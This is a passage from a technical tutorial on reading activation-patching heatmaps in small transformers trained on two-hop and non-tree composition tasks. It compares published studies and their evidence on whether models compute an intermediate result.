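Wang and colleagues test each state by changing the token at that state's own position. Their inputs are an entity and two relations, which correspond to x1, x2 and x3. For the x2 column, they change x2, and the strong effect they find there at layer 5 fits all three explanations. Their claim that this state holds b also depends on their logit lens results, where b is prominent in the state. For the x1 column, however, they change only x1. The circuit they report leaves out the x1 state at layer 5, which counts against the explanation that the tokens are read separately.

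### Changing both tokens so that b changes

Now let the corrupted input be "George's mother", so that both tokens differ and b changes from Michelle to Barbara. Chang and colleagues use this change for their causal tracing. The predicted gain of the alternative answer is:

| After layer | Abstracted b | Tokens carried together | Tokens read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
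| 3 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 (embeddings) | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

The bottom rows are dark even though both tokens matter, because patching either one alone doesn't give 1925. Patching "George" alone gives "George's wife", and the model answers 1946. Patching "mother" alone gives "Barack's mother", Ann Dunham, and the model answers 1942. The x2 column turns bright at layer 2 because, from there on, a single state contains all the information the later layers need about both new tokens.

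If the model reads the tokens separately, no such state exists below the top of the last column. Both input columns are dark at every layer, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model ignores x1 and x2. They are dark because restoring one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted, as in the circuit where a component needs two intact inputs.

Scoring the loss of the original answer makes the missing cells visible:

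| After layer | Abstracted b | Tokens carried together | Tokens read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 0 (embeddings) | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |

Replacing either token is enough to destroy the answer 1964, so every state that still carries one of them to a later component is bright for loss. It therefore helps to plot the loss score beside the score for the alternative answer. A cell that is bright only for loss holds part of the information the model needs, while a cell that is bright for both holds all of the needed information that differs between the two inputs.

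The weakness of a loss score is that any damage to the model lowers the probability of t. One remedy is to patch the x1 and x2 columns together in the same row. If the model reads the tokens separately, this joint patch should produce t*, which damage alone would not do. Another remedy is to score the mixed answer. Patching "George" into the x1 column should make the model output 1946, which is specific enough to distinguish a working computation from a broken one.

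Anyone who scores mixed answers in a trained model should first check that the model gets the mixed inputs right. Chang and colleagues build their training examples from only 70% of the entries in each lookup table, so a random mixed input has about a 49% chance of using a seen entry in both tables. On inputs that need an unseen entry, their models do no better than chance. A random guess will rarely be t or t*, so the two maps above should still hold.

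Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making narrow changes when exploring a model and testing a wide range of inputs when confirming a proposed circuit. A researcher following this advice would first change x1 alone, then change both tokens to check the result.

### Changing both tokens while keeping b the same

If a state represents b and nothing else that matters, replacing it with the corresponding state from any other input with the same b should leave the answer unchanged. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) turns this reasoning into a general method for testing explanations of neural networks. In one of its examples, the hypothesis is that an internal value represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number greater than 3, so if the hypothesis is right, a researcher can copy that value from one run to the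 other without changing the model's behaviour.

Such a test needs a second input with the same b. Random tables have many of these. With 50 tokens, 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs differ from (x1, x2) in both places, and about 48 of them lead to the same b. Suitable inputs are less common in natural language, and mixing them can produce a phrase that describes nobody. For example, "Malia's mother" and "Barack's wife" refer to the same person, but one mixture of them is "Malia's wife", who doesn't exist.

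Since b and x3 are unchanged, t* is the same as t. The normalised score then has a denominator of zero and is undefined, so the researcher has to score the loss of the original answer:

| After layer | Abstracted b | Tokens carried together | Tokens read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
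| 0 (embeddings) | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |

If the model computes b as an intermediate result, the lower cells are bright because patching one token creates a mixed pair with a different b. From layer 2 on, the x2 column is dark because the patch replaces Michelle with Michelle. If the model reads the tokens separately, both columns stay bright until layer 4 because each patch still replaces only one token of the pair.

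A dark cell alone is weak evidence here, because a cell is also dark if the model never uses that state. The informative cells are bright when b changes and dark when it doesn't.

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made this kind of comparison in GPT-J. They patched between sums with different results, then between sums with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. They held the final answer fixed rather than an intermediate result, but the logic is the same. In the early layers, MLP outputs at the number tokens had a strong effect in both settings. At the last token, MLP outputs around layer 20 had a strong effect when the result changed and a far smaller one when it stayed the same. The attention outputs that mattered most were in roughly the same layers in both settings. They concluded that attention carries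 information about the numbers to the last token, where the MLPs turn it into the result.

Their score averages the relative changes in the probabilities of the two answers, so it remains defined when the answers coincide. Its meaning changes, however. Write p for the probability of the shared answer before the patch and q for its probability afterwards. The formula then simplifies to

$$\frac{(q-p)^2}{2pq}$$

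The score counts both increases and decreases in the answer's probability. A patch that halves the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.25, and so does one that doubles it from 0.4 to 0.8. When the answers differ, the tiny denominator that Zhang and Nanda pointed out inflates the score, so part of the drop between the two settings comes from how the score is calculated.

The layer where the effect peaks is better evidence than the size of the peak. At the last token, the MLPs with the largest effect were in layers 19 and 20 when the result changed, and in layers 14 to 18 when it did not. For attention, layer 13 contributed most in both cases.

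### Why the map doesn't reveal the form of the state

In all the tables so far, the columns for an abstracted b and for tokens carried together are identical. A different choice of tokens would not separate them. Suppose that after layer 3 everything the later layers use about x1 and x2 is in one state S in the x2 column, and let g stand for what the later layers do with that state and x3. The model's answer to the clean input is

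$$g(S(x_1, x_2),\, x_3)$$

A patch replaces S with the state from the corrupted run, and the answer becomes

$$g(S(x_1', x_2'),\, x_3)$$

But this is the model's ordinary answer to the corrupted input. If the model gets that input right, the patch will produce the right answer whatever S contains. S could be a code for Michelle that is the same in every context, the words "Malia" and "mother" side by side, or an arbitrary code for that pair. In each case, the later layers already produced the right answer from the same state in the corrupted run.

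Keeping b the same doesn't get around this. Even if "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" have different codes, swapping them doesn't change the answer, because the patch carries over the whole new code and the later layers map both codes to 1964.

Redwood Research acknowledges a similar limit in its method, causal scrubbing, which tests whether a component groups inputs the way a hypothesis claims. Redwood says this is a weaker claim than the full hypothesis, and that testing it is not enough to rule out every wrong hypothesis. For instance, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data.

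The argument helps interpret an experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on individual facts and on two-hop questions built from some of those facts. Then, in a two-hop question, they replaced the layer 5 state in the x2 column, where b should be, with a state for the same b from a different fact. They counted the patch as a success if the model still gave the original answer.

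The experiment has two good controls. Replacing the state with random noise lowered performance, so the model was not ignoring that position. Zhang and colleagues also took the representation of the second relation from a question with a different answer, so the last column could not already contain the original answer.

Success was low early in training. It rose first for states taken from facts the model had also used in two-hop training, at the same time as accuracy on new combinations of those facts. It rose later for states taken from facts the model had only seen individually, along with accuracy on questions that used such a fact for the first step. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model generalises because its representations of the same entity become aligned across contexts.

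The low early success means that the later layers could not use a state for the same b from another context, so at that stage the model had no shared code for b that worked everywhere. The later rise is more ambiguous. In a model whose attention runs only from left to right, the state at a fact's relation is the same whether or not a second relation follows. If the later layers use nothing else about the first hop, a patched run should therefore give the model's ordinary answer to the two-hop question that starts with the new fact. Patching success would then rise with accuracy on such questions, whether the model represents b in a unified way or carries the tokens together.

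High accuracy on new combinations makes one version of "tokens carried together" less likely, the one in which later layers memorise an answer for each pair and each x3. But the model could still carry both tokens to the last column and compute b there, so it would have an intermediate result in a different place from the state under test. Under "tokens read separately", the last column might also collect x1 and x2, compute b from them and then compute t. A map in which x1 never reaches the x2 column therefore rules out b in that column, but the model could still compute b elsewhere.

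### Reading the edges of a bright band

A bright band shows the layers at which information is stored, and a single layer at the bottom could have produced a band twenty layers tall. In the idealised model, for example, the x2 column is still bright after layer 3 when b changes, even though layer 3 does nothing.

The edges of the band are more useful. If the x2 column first turns bright after layer 2, layer 2 brought in the missing information. If the column is still bright after layer 3 but dark after layer 4, layer 4 was the last to read that information, because its attention reads the states left by layer 3. In general, the last layer to read the information is one above the top of the band, and the last column should turn bright at that layer.

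The lower edge shows up differently depending on which tokens change. When only x1 changes, the edge is where the x2 column goes from dark to bright and the x1 column goes dark. When both tokens change and t* is scored, it is at the first bright cell in the x2 column. When the change keeps b the same, it is where the x2 column goes from bright to dark. In the idealised model, all three are at layer 2. If they fall at different layers in a real model, the information is probably taking more than one route.

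The lower edge marks the layer where x1 arrives, which may be before the model computes b. Suppose attention brings x1 into the x2 column in layer 2, but the MLP that looks up b is in layer 3. The state then holds the two tokens after layer 2 and b after layer 3. Both cells are bright, for the reason given above, so the map looks the same as it would if the model had computed b in layer 2.

The upper edge marks the last layer where a later column reads the information, though later columns may also have read it in earlier layers. Suppose the last column reads the x2 column in two layers and gets half of the effect, measured by logit difference, each time. A patch before the first reading has the full effect and a patch between the two has half, so the band fades over several rows. Averaging over inputs that the model handles in different layers can produce the same fade.

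Other methods can support an interpretation of the edges. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to their eight-layer model and found strong evidence of b in the x2 column by layer 5. After that layer, the last column's score for the second relation began to fall while its score for the final answer rose. This suggests that the second step starts above layer 5, so the x2 column should matter at layer 5 and lose its effect in the layers above.

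### The non-tree task

In the non-tree task, x2 affects the answer through b and also directly:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_2,\, x_3)$$

Any model that solves this task has to get x2 itself to the last column, whether or not it computes b. Suppose an idealised model with an abstracted b stores both x2 and b in the x2 column, and the last column reads them in layer 4.

Changing x1 alone gives the same maps as before. The direct route carries x2, which is the same in both runs, so only the route through b contributes. A bright x2 column still means that information about x1 has arrived there. Changing both tokens so that b changes also gives the same maps, because the state in the x2 column supplies both the new b and the new x2.

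Keeping b the same is where the task makes a difference. The new x2 now changes the answer directly, so t* differs from t in about 98% of cases with 50 tokens, and the normalised score is usable again. For a model with an abstracted b, the predicted loss of the original answer in the two tasks is:

| After layer | Two-hop task | Non-tree task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
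| 2 | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 0 (embeddings) | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |

The bright x2 column differs from the two-hop pattern and shows that the state depends on more than b. This is not evidence against abstraction, because every correct model has to pass x2 on. The map would look the same whether the state had separate codes for b and x2 or the mixed code for (b, x2) that Chang and colleagues found in their trained model. They identified the mixed code by comparing how similar the states were to one another, which a patching map cannot show.

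Keeping x2 and changing x1 to another token that gives the same b can't distinguish the explanations. With 50 tokens and random tables, about 63% of inputs have at least one such token. But the corrupted input then has the same answer as the clean one under every explanation, and patching creates no mixed pairs, so the map shows no effect anywhere.

The non-tree task is most informative when the last column reads x2 directly in an early layer and later takes only b from the x2 column. Patching the upper part of the x2 column then combines a state computed from the new x2 with a last column that already holds the old x2. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the argument about g no longer applies. If b is the same in both runs and the patch leaves the original answer unchanged, the later layers can use a state that came from a different x2. This is some evidence for an abstracted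 b, though later layers that recompute b from a pair of tokens could produce the same result. A researcher can recognise this arrangement by changing x2 alone, which will affect the last column in an early layer.

### What each result rules out

In the table below, "gathered" covers both an abstracted b and tokens carried together, because none of these changes distinguishes the two in the idealised model. Each prediction assumes the information takes a single route.

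| Task and change | Score | If gathered in the x2 column | If read separately | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop, x1 only | Alternative answer | Bright cells move from x1 to x2 to the last column | x1 stays bright until the last column reads it, and x2 is dark | A bright x2 rules out purely separate reading. A dark x2 rules out b in that column. |
| Two-hop, x2 only | Either | x2 is bright until the last column reads it | The same | Nothing |
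| Two-hop, both tokens, b changes | Alternative answer | x2 turns bright once x1 has arrived | x1 and x2 are both dark | A bright x2 rules out purely separate reading. Two dark columns do not show that the tokens are irrelevant. |
| Two-hop, both tokens, b changes | Loss of original answer | x1 and x2 are bright at first, then only x2 | x1 and x2 are both bright until the last column reads them | An x1 column that stays bright up to that reading rules out the x2 column as the only route. |
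| Two-hop, both tokens, b kept | Loss of original answer | x1 and x2 are bright at first, then every cell is dark | x1 and x2 are both bright until the last column reads them | An x2 column that stays bright up to that reading rules out b in that column as the only route. A dark one does not show that the state is abstracted. |
| Non-tree, x1 only | Alternative answer | As in the two-hop task | As in the two-hop task | As in the two-hop task |
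| Non-tree, both tokens, b kept | Alternative answer | x2 turns bright once x1 has arrived | x1 and x2 are both dark | A bright x2 rules out purely separate reading, but not an abstracted b. |

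## Reading the maps of small trained transformers

The predicted maps describe an idealised model. To find out what trained models do, researchers train small transformers from scratch on invented facts, so they know every fact the model was trained on and in which combinations. Wang and colleagues used a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations linking it to other entities, giving 40,000 facts of the form "Barack, wife, Michelle". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all these facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. As before, x1 is the starting entity, x2 and x3 are the relations, and b is the entity in the middle.

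### A route that forms late in training

After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data but still failed on most new questions. Its accuracy on new questions kept rising and was close to perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Wang and colleagues traced 300 two-hop questions at successive checkpoints of a run in which two-hop questions outnumbered the facts behind them nine to one. They measured the share of questions for which a patch changed the model's top answer. All 300 were training questions, which the model answered correctly throughout grokking, so changes in the map reflect changes in how it reached its answers.

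The circuit found after grokking divides at layer 5. The lower layers look up the first fact and store its result, b, in the x2 column, while x3 stays in its own column. The upper layers use b and x3 from those two columns to look up the second fact.

Two parts of this circuit grew stronger during grokking. The x2 state at layer 5 had a very weak effect on the answer at first and a much stronger one later. The logit lens showed x3 more and more clearly in the last column at layer 5. But b was prominent in the x2 column throughout.

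Every replacement of x2 changed the model's answer, so information about the new relation had to be present somewhere at layer 5. It can't have been in the x1 column, because attention never carries information about x2 leftward. Since patching the x2 column had only a weak effect in the early model, the last column must already have collected most of what it needed about x2. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early model was mostly memorising, by linking all three tokens directly to the answer. The map fits that account, although it doesn't show what form the information took once it reached the last column.

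The early model had b in the x2 column but hardly used it. The column contained b because the training data include "Barack, wife, Michelle" as a separate fact, so the column has to produce Michelle whenever the input stops at "wife". The column is the same when "born in" follows. A researcher who relied on the logit lens at this stage would have seen the first half of two-hop reasoning in a model that was mostly memorising. The early model is a trained counterpart of the three-cell network, in which a probe found a sum that did not affect the output.

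The bright x2 column seen after grokking fits all three explanations, so the growth of the patching effect is better evidence. The effect grew over the same period as accuracy on new questions, and it grew on questions the model already answered correctly.

Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. With nine two-hop questions per fact, a memorising model stores about 342,000 answers on top of the 40,000 facts. The two-step circuit stores the facts in the lower layers and again in the upper layers, for a total of at most 80,000. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, favours the solution that stores less. Consistent with this explanation, stronger weight decay sped up grokking.

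The circuit also explains why the model never learned to answer two-hop questions built from the remaining 5% of facts, even after two million steps. Those facts appeared in training only on their own, so training gave the model no incentive to store them in the upper layers, where the second lookup happens. If that is the cause, sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help, and a variant that did so generalised better.

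### Two lookups side by side

In the study's second task, the model compares two entities on an attribute such as age. The input is an attribute a and two entities, e1 and e2, and the answer is one of three labels, such as younger, contemporary or older. There are 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, each with 20 possible values. The intermediate results are the two entities' values for that attribute, v1 and v2.

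Here the circuit looks up both facts in the lower layers. By layer 5, the e1 column holds v1 and the last column, which belongs to e2, holds v2. The upper layers compare the two values and fetch the right label from the attribute's column, which already holds all three labels. Both lookups use the same layers, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. The model generalised to facts it had never seen in a comparison, while the two-hop model could not generalise in this way.

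The patching evidence for v1 has the same weakness as before: replacing e1 and patching its column will change the answer whether the state holds v1 or just the identity of e1. The claim that the state holds v1 therefore rests on the logit lens, which gives stronger evidence here than in the two-hop task. v1 became visible only gradually, during grokking. Its visibility is also less likely to be a by-product of learning single facts, because the attribute comes after the entity in a single fact but before it in a comparison, so single-fact training never requires the model to output a value at the e1 column.

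Another test would be to replace e1 with a different entity that has the same attribute value. If the upper layers use only v1, a patch at layer 5 should not change the answer.

### Whether grokking changes the circuit

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, challenge the idea that grokking gives a model a new way of reasoning. They used the same kind of data, again with 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, but a transformer that reuses its layers, which lets it learn to answer two-hop questions about facts it has only seen individually. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the right b for these questions began to show up in the middle layers under the logit lens. The model reliably turned b into the right answer only after about a million steps in total.

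They then trained a second model with extra training questions that used each held-out fact as a first or second step, whichever the test required. This model needed only 300,000 steps, and whenever it answered a test question correctly, the lens showed b in the middle layers. He and colleagues conclude that the two models follow identical paths. In their account, the model forms a path early for the facts it has practised combining, and grokking slowly connects the other facts to that path.

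This may not contradict Wang and colleagues, who saw a memorising route give way to a two-step one, because the two studies trained on different mixtures of data. Wang and colleagues traced that change at a ratio of nine two-hop questions per fact, whereas He and colleagues used 18. At 18, the standard model of Wang and colleagues reached 96.7% on new combinations of practised facts before it finished fitting the training data, so a similar period of memorisation may hardly exist at that ratio. The grokking that remains concerns the held-out facts.

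The evidence that the paths are "identical" is also weaker than the word suggests, because it comes from the logit lens without patching. The logit lens can show b in the middle layers of two models even if only one of them depends on it. Early checkpoints of the two-hop model, for example, showed b without depending on it.

A third model gives the lens readings some independent support. He and colleagues trained it with the held-out facts added only as second steps. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the lens didn't find b on the way to its answers. They then fine-tuned their models on 2,000 new facts. The models in which the lens had found b could immediately use a new fact as the first step, but not as the second. The third model learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. The lens readings therefore matched a difference in behaviour, which would be unlikely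 if the lens were only finding information the models didn't use.

### States that cluster by b

In these studies the model is trained on each first step separately, with b as the correct answer. Chang and colleagues instead trained their two-hop model only on complete questions, three tokens followed by t, so it must learn from the answers alone that some pairs (x1, x2) are interchangeable. Two pairs with the same b give the same answer for every x3. If the training data include both pairs with a few of the same x3 values, the model can use the answers it has seen for one pair to answer questions about the other.

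They graded test questions by the strength of this evidence. A question's grade is the largest k for which a chain of substitutions links it to a training question, with each substitution supported by at least k shared values of x3. In a model with 50 tokens and 10,000 training examples, accuracy rose early on questions with a high k and much later on those with a low k. On questions with no such chain, it stayed at chance, about 1 in 50. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect for sequences of functions. Models trained only on final outputs could handle new sequences when a training sequence computed the same thing overall, but accuracy dropped to near zero without that overlap.

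To see whether interchangeable pairs get similar states, Chang and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. For each layer and column they computed

$$\text{gap} = \overline{\cos}_{\text{same } b} - \overline{\cos}_{\text{different } b}$$

The first term is the average similarity between states from questions with the same b, and the second is the average similarity between states from questions with different b. If these averages are 0.8 and 0.1, the gap is 0.7. A gap near 0 means sharing b makes no difference to how similar two states are.

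The gap was large in the x2 column and grew with k. A plot of the states at layer 3 shows them grouped by b, while questions at chance level showed no clustering. A patching map can't provide this kind of evidence. Pairs such as "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" share no tokens, so we wouldn't expect their states to look alike if each state just carried its two tokens.

Chang and colleagues then made causal maps. They changed both x1 and x2 so that b changed, patched corrupted states into the clean run, and scored the normalised gain of the alternative answer. The effects were concentrated in the lower layers of the x2 column, where the states clustered. They found the same with 70, 100, 150 and 200 tokens. For this change and this score, strong effects in the x2 column rule out purely separate reading of x1 and x2.

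They say that the maps confirm a causal role for the clusters, which goes a little too far. The patch replaces the whole state, including whatever it holds besides the part shared by states with the same b. The maps show that the answer depends on these states, and the cosine gap shows that states with the same b are similar, but neither shows that the later layers use this similarity. Showing that requires intervening on only part of a state.

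In their results, the cosine gap depended strongly on k, but the causal maps looked similar for all k, with effects differing only slightly in location and strength. Whole-state patching should produce similar maps across k, since a patch's effect doesn't depend on whether the state resembles others with the same b.

Two longer tasks gave similar results. In the parallel task the answer is

$$t = f_3(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, f_2(x_3, x_4))$$

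so there are two intermediate results, b1 from the first two tokens and b2 from the last two. States clustered by b1 in the x2 and x3 columns and by b2 in the x4 column. The clustering at x3 is notable because x3 plays no part in b1, so attention must have copied the information there. In the three-hop task, where b1 is combined with x3 to give b2, the x3 column clustered by both. For each task, Chang and colleagues changed b1 and b2 in separate maps and found causal effects where the states clustered.

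### Why the logit lens can miss a b that the model uses

The logit lens did not find b in the two-hop model of Chang and colleagues, even though the states clustered by b and patching them changed the answer. They compared this model with a second one, for which f1 and f2 were the same table. The second model also trained on all 2,500 first steps as separate examples, with b as the target. In that model, the lens found b in the x2 column from layer 3 to layer 8. (Their appendix contradicts itself about whether a high or a low score means a match, but it draws the same conclusion throughout.)

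The lens fails on the first model because the training data don't determine which vocabulary token names which value of b. Suppose we swap the names of two values of b, so that f1 outputs token 7 wherever it used to output token 12 and vice versa, and we swap the matching rows of f2. Every complete question keeps its answer, so the training data are exactly the same. The model can sort pairs into the right 50 groups, but it could match those groups to the 50 token names only by accident.

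Training on first steps fixes the names of the intermediate results, because the model then has to output b. Using one table for both steps may help too, since b then plays the same role as a starting token. Chang and colleagues made both changes at once, so their comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

This also explains why the lens worked so well in the models trained on single facts such as "Barack, wife, Michelle". If the lens finds no intermediate result in one of those models, that is stronger evidence that the result is absent than it would be in a model that has never had to output its intermediate results.

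### The non-tree map

The non-tree task, in which x2 also affects the answer directly, was much harder to learn. With 50 tokens, the two-hop model generalised fully from about 20,000 examples. The non-tree model failed even with 50,000, out of roughly 61,000 possible combinations of the table entries used in training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. The standard model reached 96% accuracy on unseen combinations only after 36,000 passes through the data.

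Chang and colleagues report that in all three of their maps of this model, the answer depended strongly on states in both the x1 and x2 columns. They interpret this to mean that the model relies on direct access to both tokens and doesn't compute an abstracted intermediate result. They describe this as a sharp contrast with the two-hop model.

Testing this reading requires knowing which tokens changed. According to the caption, the first map uses a different b, the second uses the same b with a different x2, and the third uses a different b with a different x2. The caption doesn't list the replaced tokens, but most of them can be inferred from how the model works. Only x1 can affect the x1 column, so if patching that column had an effect in all three maps, x1 changed in all three. The first map presumably kept x2 fixed, since the third is described as changing both b and x2, which would mean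 the first changed only x1. The other two changed both x1 and x2.

If the figure uses the same score as the two-hop maps, the gain of the alternative answer t*, the predictions are:

| Condition | Tokens changed | If gathered in the x2 column | If read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different b | x1 (inferred) | x1 bright in the lower layers, x2 bright above | x1 bright until the last column reads it, x2 dark |
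| Same b, different x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 dark, x2 bright once x1 has arrived | Both dark |
| Different b, different x2 | x1 and x2 | x1 dark, x2 bright once x1 has arrived | Both dark |

The first map is evidence against direct access. With x2 fixed, a strong effect in the x2 column means that the model brought information about x1 into that column and used it from there. A model that gathers the tokens should produce strong effects in both columns, while direct access would have produced no effect in the x2 column.

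In the other two maps, neither explanation predicts a strong effect in the x1 column, because patching that column pairs the new x1 with the old x2. The model should then output t* only about one time in 50, so the average effect should be close to zero.

So the description doesn't match the formula. These maps may use another score, such as the loss of the original answer, in which case both columns are bright in the lower layers under every explanation. Or the sentence about all three maps may be too broad, and the strong x1 effect appears mainly in the first. Neither possibility makes the maps evidence for direct access.

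The layers could still provide such evidence. If the x1 column stayed bright well above the layer where x1's information enters the x2 column, some of that information would be reaching the last column by another route. Chang and colleagues refer to the columns in their argument but don't discuss the layers.

The contrast with the two-hop task is also weaker than it looks. The two-hop maps come from changing both tokens, which keeps the x1 column dark on this score whatever the model does. Changing x1 alone will produce a bright x1 column in either task. A fair comparison of the models would make the same change in both.

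### What the clusters add in the non-tree model

Chang and colleagues have other evidence that the non-tree model lacks a unified code for b. Its states had a cosine gap near zero when grouped by b, but a large one when grouped by the pair (b, x2). In the main text they conclude that the model forms a separate version of b for each x2. This differs from claiming that the model has direct access to both tokens, because a model that simply reads x1 and x2 doesn't need separate versions of b.

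The near-zero gap for b means that any shared code for b makes up only a small part of the state. If the state instead consisted of two parts of equal length at right angles, one for b and one for x2, two states with the same b and different x2 would have a similarity of 0.5, and the gap for b would also be about 0.5. A small shared code could still exist and affect the layers that read it.

The large gap for (b, x2) is harder to interpret because it mixes the effect of b with the effect of x2. If states encoded only x2, any two with the same (b, x2) would be identical, with a similarity of 1. Other pairs would share x2 only about 2% of the time, so their average similarity would be about 0.02 and the gap about 0.98. Grouping the same states by b would give a gap of roughly zero. An x2 column with no trace of b would therefore produce the pattern Chang and colleagues report. A better test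 would compare only states with the same x2, to see whether those that also share b are more alike.

The test questions combine table entries that appeared in training. The second table takes b, x2 and x3, so each test question shares these three values with some training question but has a different x1. Because the tables are random, the model can answer only by treating the two x1 tokens as equivalent when they come with this x2. A model that gets 96% of these questions right must therefore group x1 tokens by b for each x2 somewhere.

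Accuracy alone doesn't show where that grouping happens, and it could be in the last column. The first map suggests that information about x1 passes through the x2 column before reaching the last column. Together, these results suggest that the x2 column most likely holds a code for (b, x2), and that direct access to separate tokens is unlikely to be the main route. That conclusion rests on one trained model and on an inference about which token was changed to produce the first map.

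### Maps that average over two kinds of pairs

In some tasks, only part of the computation uses an intermediate result, so averaging can produce maps that are easy to misread. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) gives an example for models that compose permutations, which are reorderings of a set of items. Every permutation has a parity, which is whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps to produce.

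One algorithm in the paper first finds the parity of the final result in a fixed number of layers. It computes the rest of the result separately by combining permutations, relying on associativity, which means that any grouping of neighbours gives the same result. If the clean and corrupted inputs have different parities, a patch has to carry over both the parity and the rest. If they have the same parity, the patch needs to carry over only the rest, because the part that encodes parity is already the same in both runs.

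Averaged over both kinds of pairs, the predicted map has two regions. Patching restores 50% of the accuracy in the first, which has the shape that the associative computation would give by itself, and all of the accuracy in the second, which has the shape of the parallel computation. A score of 0.5 in the first region would mean that the patch works on the pairs with matching parity and fails on the rest, not that it partly works on every input.

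A researcher could uncover this by making a separate map for each kind of pair. The same precaution applies to b in the two-hop task, because averaging over corrupted inputs that keep b and inputs that change it hides the difference between the two cases.

### Models that write the intermediate result down

A model trained with chain of thought writes its intermediate steps before the answer, so for the two-hop task it outputs b and then t. Once written, b is an input token for the next step, so a model that reads it directly is also using the intermediate result. The two kinds of reliance then differ in whether the model reads the original x1 and x2 or the written b.

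Chang and colleagues found that writing b out reduces the data a model needs but doesn't remove the difficulty of the non-tree task. The non-tree model still made mistakes under training conditions that gave perfect accuracy on two-hop questions. In the column of the written b, its states were more alike when grouped by (b, x2) than by b, while for two-hop questions the choice of grouping made little difference. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still hasn't separated b from its context. But the model produces the answer in this column, and the answer depends on x2, so the states of any correct model would partly depend on x2 there, even if it represented b separately from its context.

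Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, made causal maps of 12-layer models trained with and without written steps. They tested the models on entities that had appeared in training only in single facts. When the models without written steps compared or sorted entities, the effects were concentrated in layers 1 to 7 and faded in the layers above. The models with written steps showed no clear pattern linking particular tokens to the answer.

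A map can lack a clear pattern even if the model used its own written steps. If those steps give Alice's height, the model can read it there or look it up again from her name. Corrupting one source leaves the other intact, so patches that corrupt one state at a time would miss both. Patching the name and the written value together would test this.

Another problem with the sorting comparison is that the model without written steps got only 18% of the held-out three-entity questions right, compared with 92% for the model with them. A map of the weaker model averaged over all of those questions would mostly show how it goes wrong. The comparison task is a fairer basis for comparing the two models, since accuracy was 91% without written steps and 96% with them.

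The model without written steps got none of the held-out two-hop questions right, so Pengmei and colleagues mapped only the model that writes b. The map shows strong effects in the middle and upper layers, in an order that suggests one lookup after another. This fits a model that reads the written b and looks up the second fact. But the map can't show what writing b changed, because there is no map of a successful model without written steps.

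During training, a model can also write intermediate steps that it does not use to reach its answer. Partway through training on comparison and sorting, the models of Pengmei and colleagues often gave the right answer after writing wrong steps, so the written values were not the ones that led to the answer. This mismatch grew, peaked and then shrank as training went on, and it was larger and lasted longer on harder versions of the tasks.

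## Testing what the located state contains

A bright cell in the x2 column shows which state to examine, but not what that state contains. To find out more, a researcher can patch the state into a run on a different question, replace only part of it, or test the individual paths from it to later columns.

### Moving the state into a different question

In the prompt "The birthplace of Barack's wife is", the relation applied second, birthplace, appears first, so the state in the "wife" column might hold Michelle or already hold the final answer, Chicago. The heatmap cell would be bright in both cases. A researcher can distinguish them by copying the state into the "mother" column of "The college of George's mother is". The model should then answer "Princeton" if the state holds Michelle, "Chicago" if it holds the final answer, or its original answer, "Smith", where Barbara Bush studied, if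 the later layers don't use the state at all.

In the two-hop task, x3 comes last, so the x2 column can't contain the finished answer. If the column holds the intermediate result, patching it should make the model output f2(b', x3), where b' comes from the source run and x3 from the destination run. Repeating the test with many values of x3 checks that the state supports second steps in general, not just a few common ones.

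A failed patch is more informative than a successful one. If the model answers "The college of Barack's wife is" correctly but gets the patched prompt wrong, then the model either depends on something outside the copied state or encodes Michelle differently when the prompt is about her birthplace. A successful patch doesn't rule out that the state only carries the input tokens together, since a state containing both "Barack" and "wife" also leads to Princeton.

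In the non-tree task, patching in the source's whole state can carry over x2 along with b. To change b alone, a researcher has to replace only part of the state.

### Distributed alignment search

A state is a list of hundreds of numbers, and there is no reason for b to have some of those numbers to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two internal cells are

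$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

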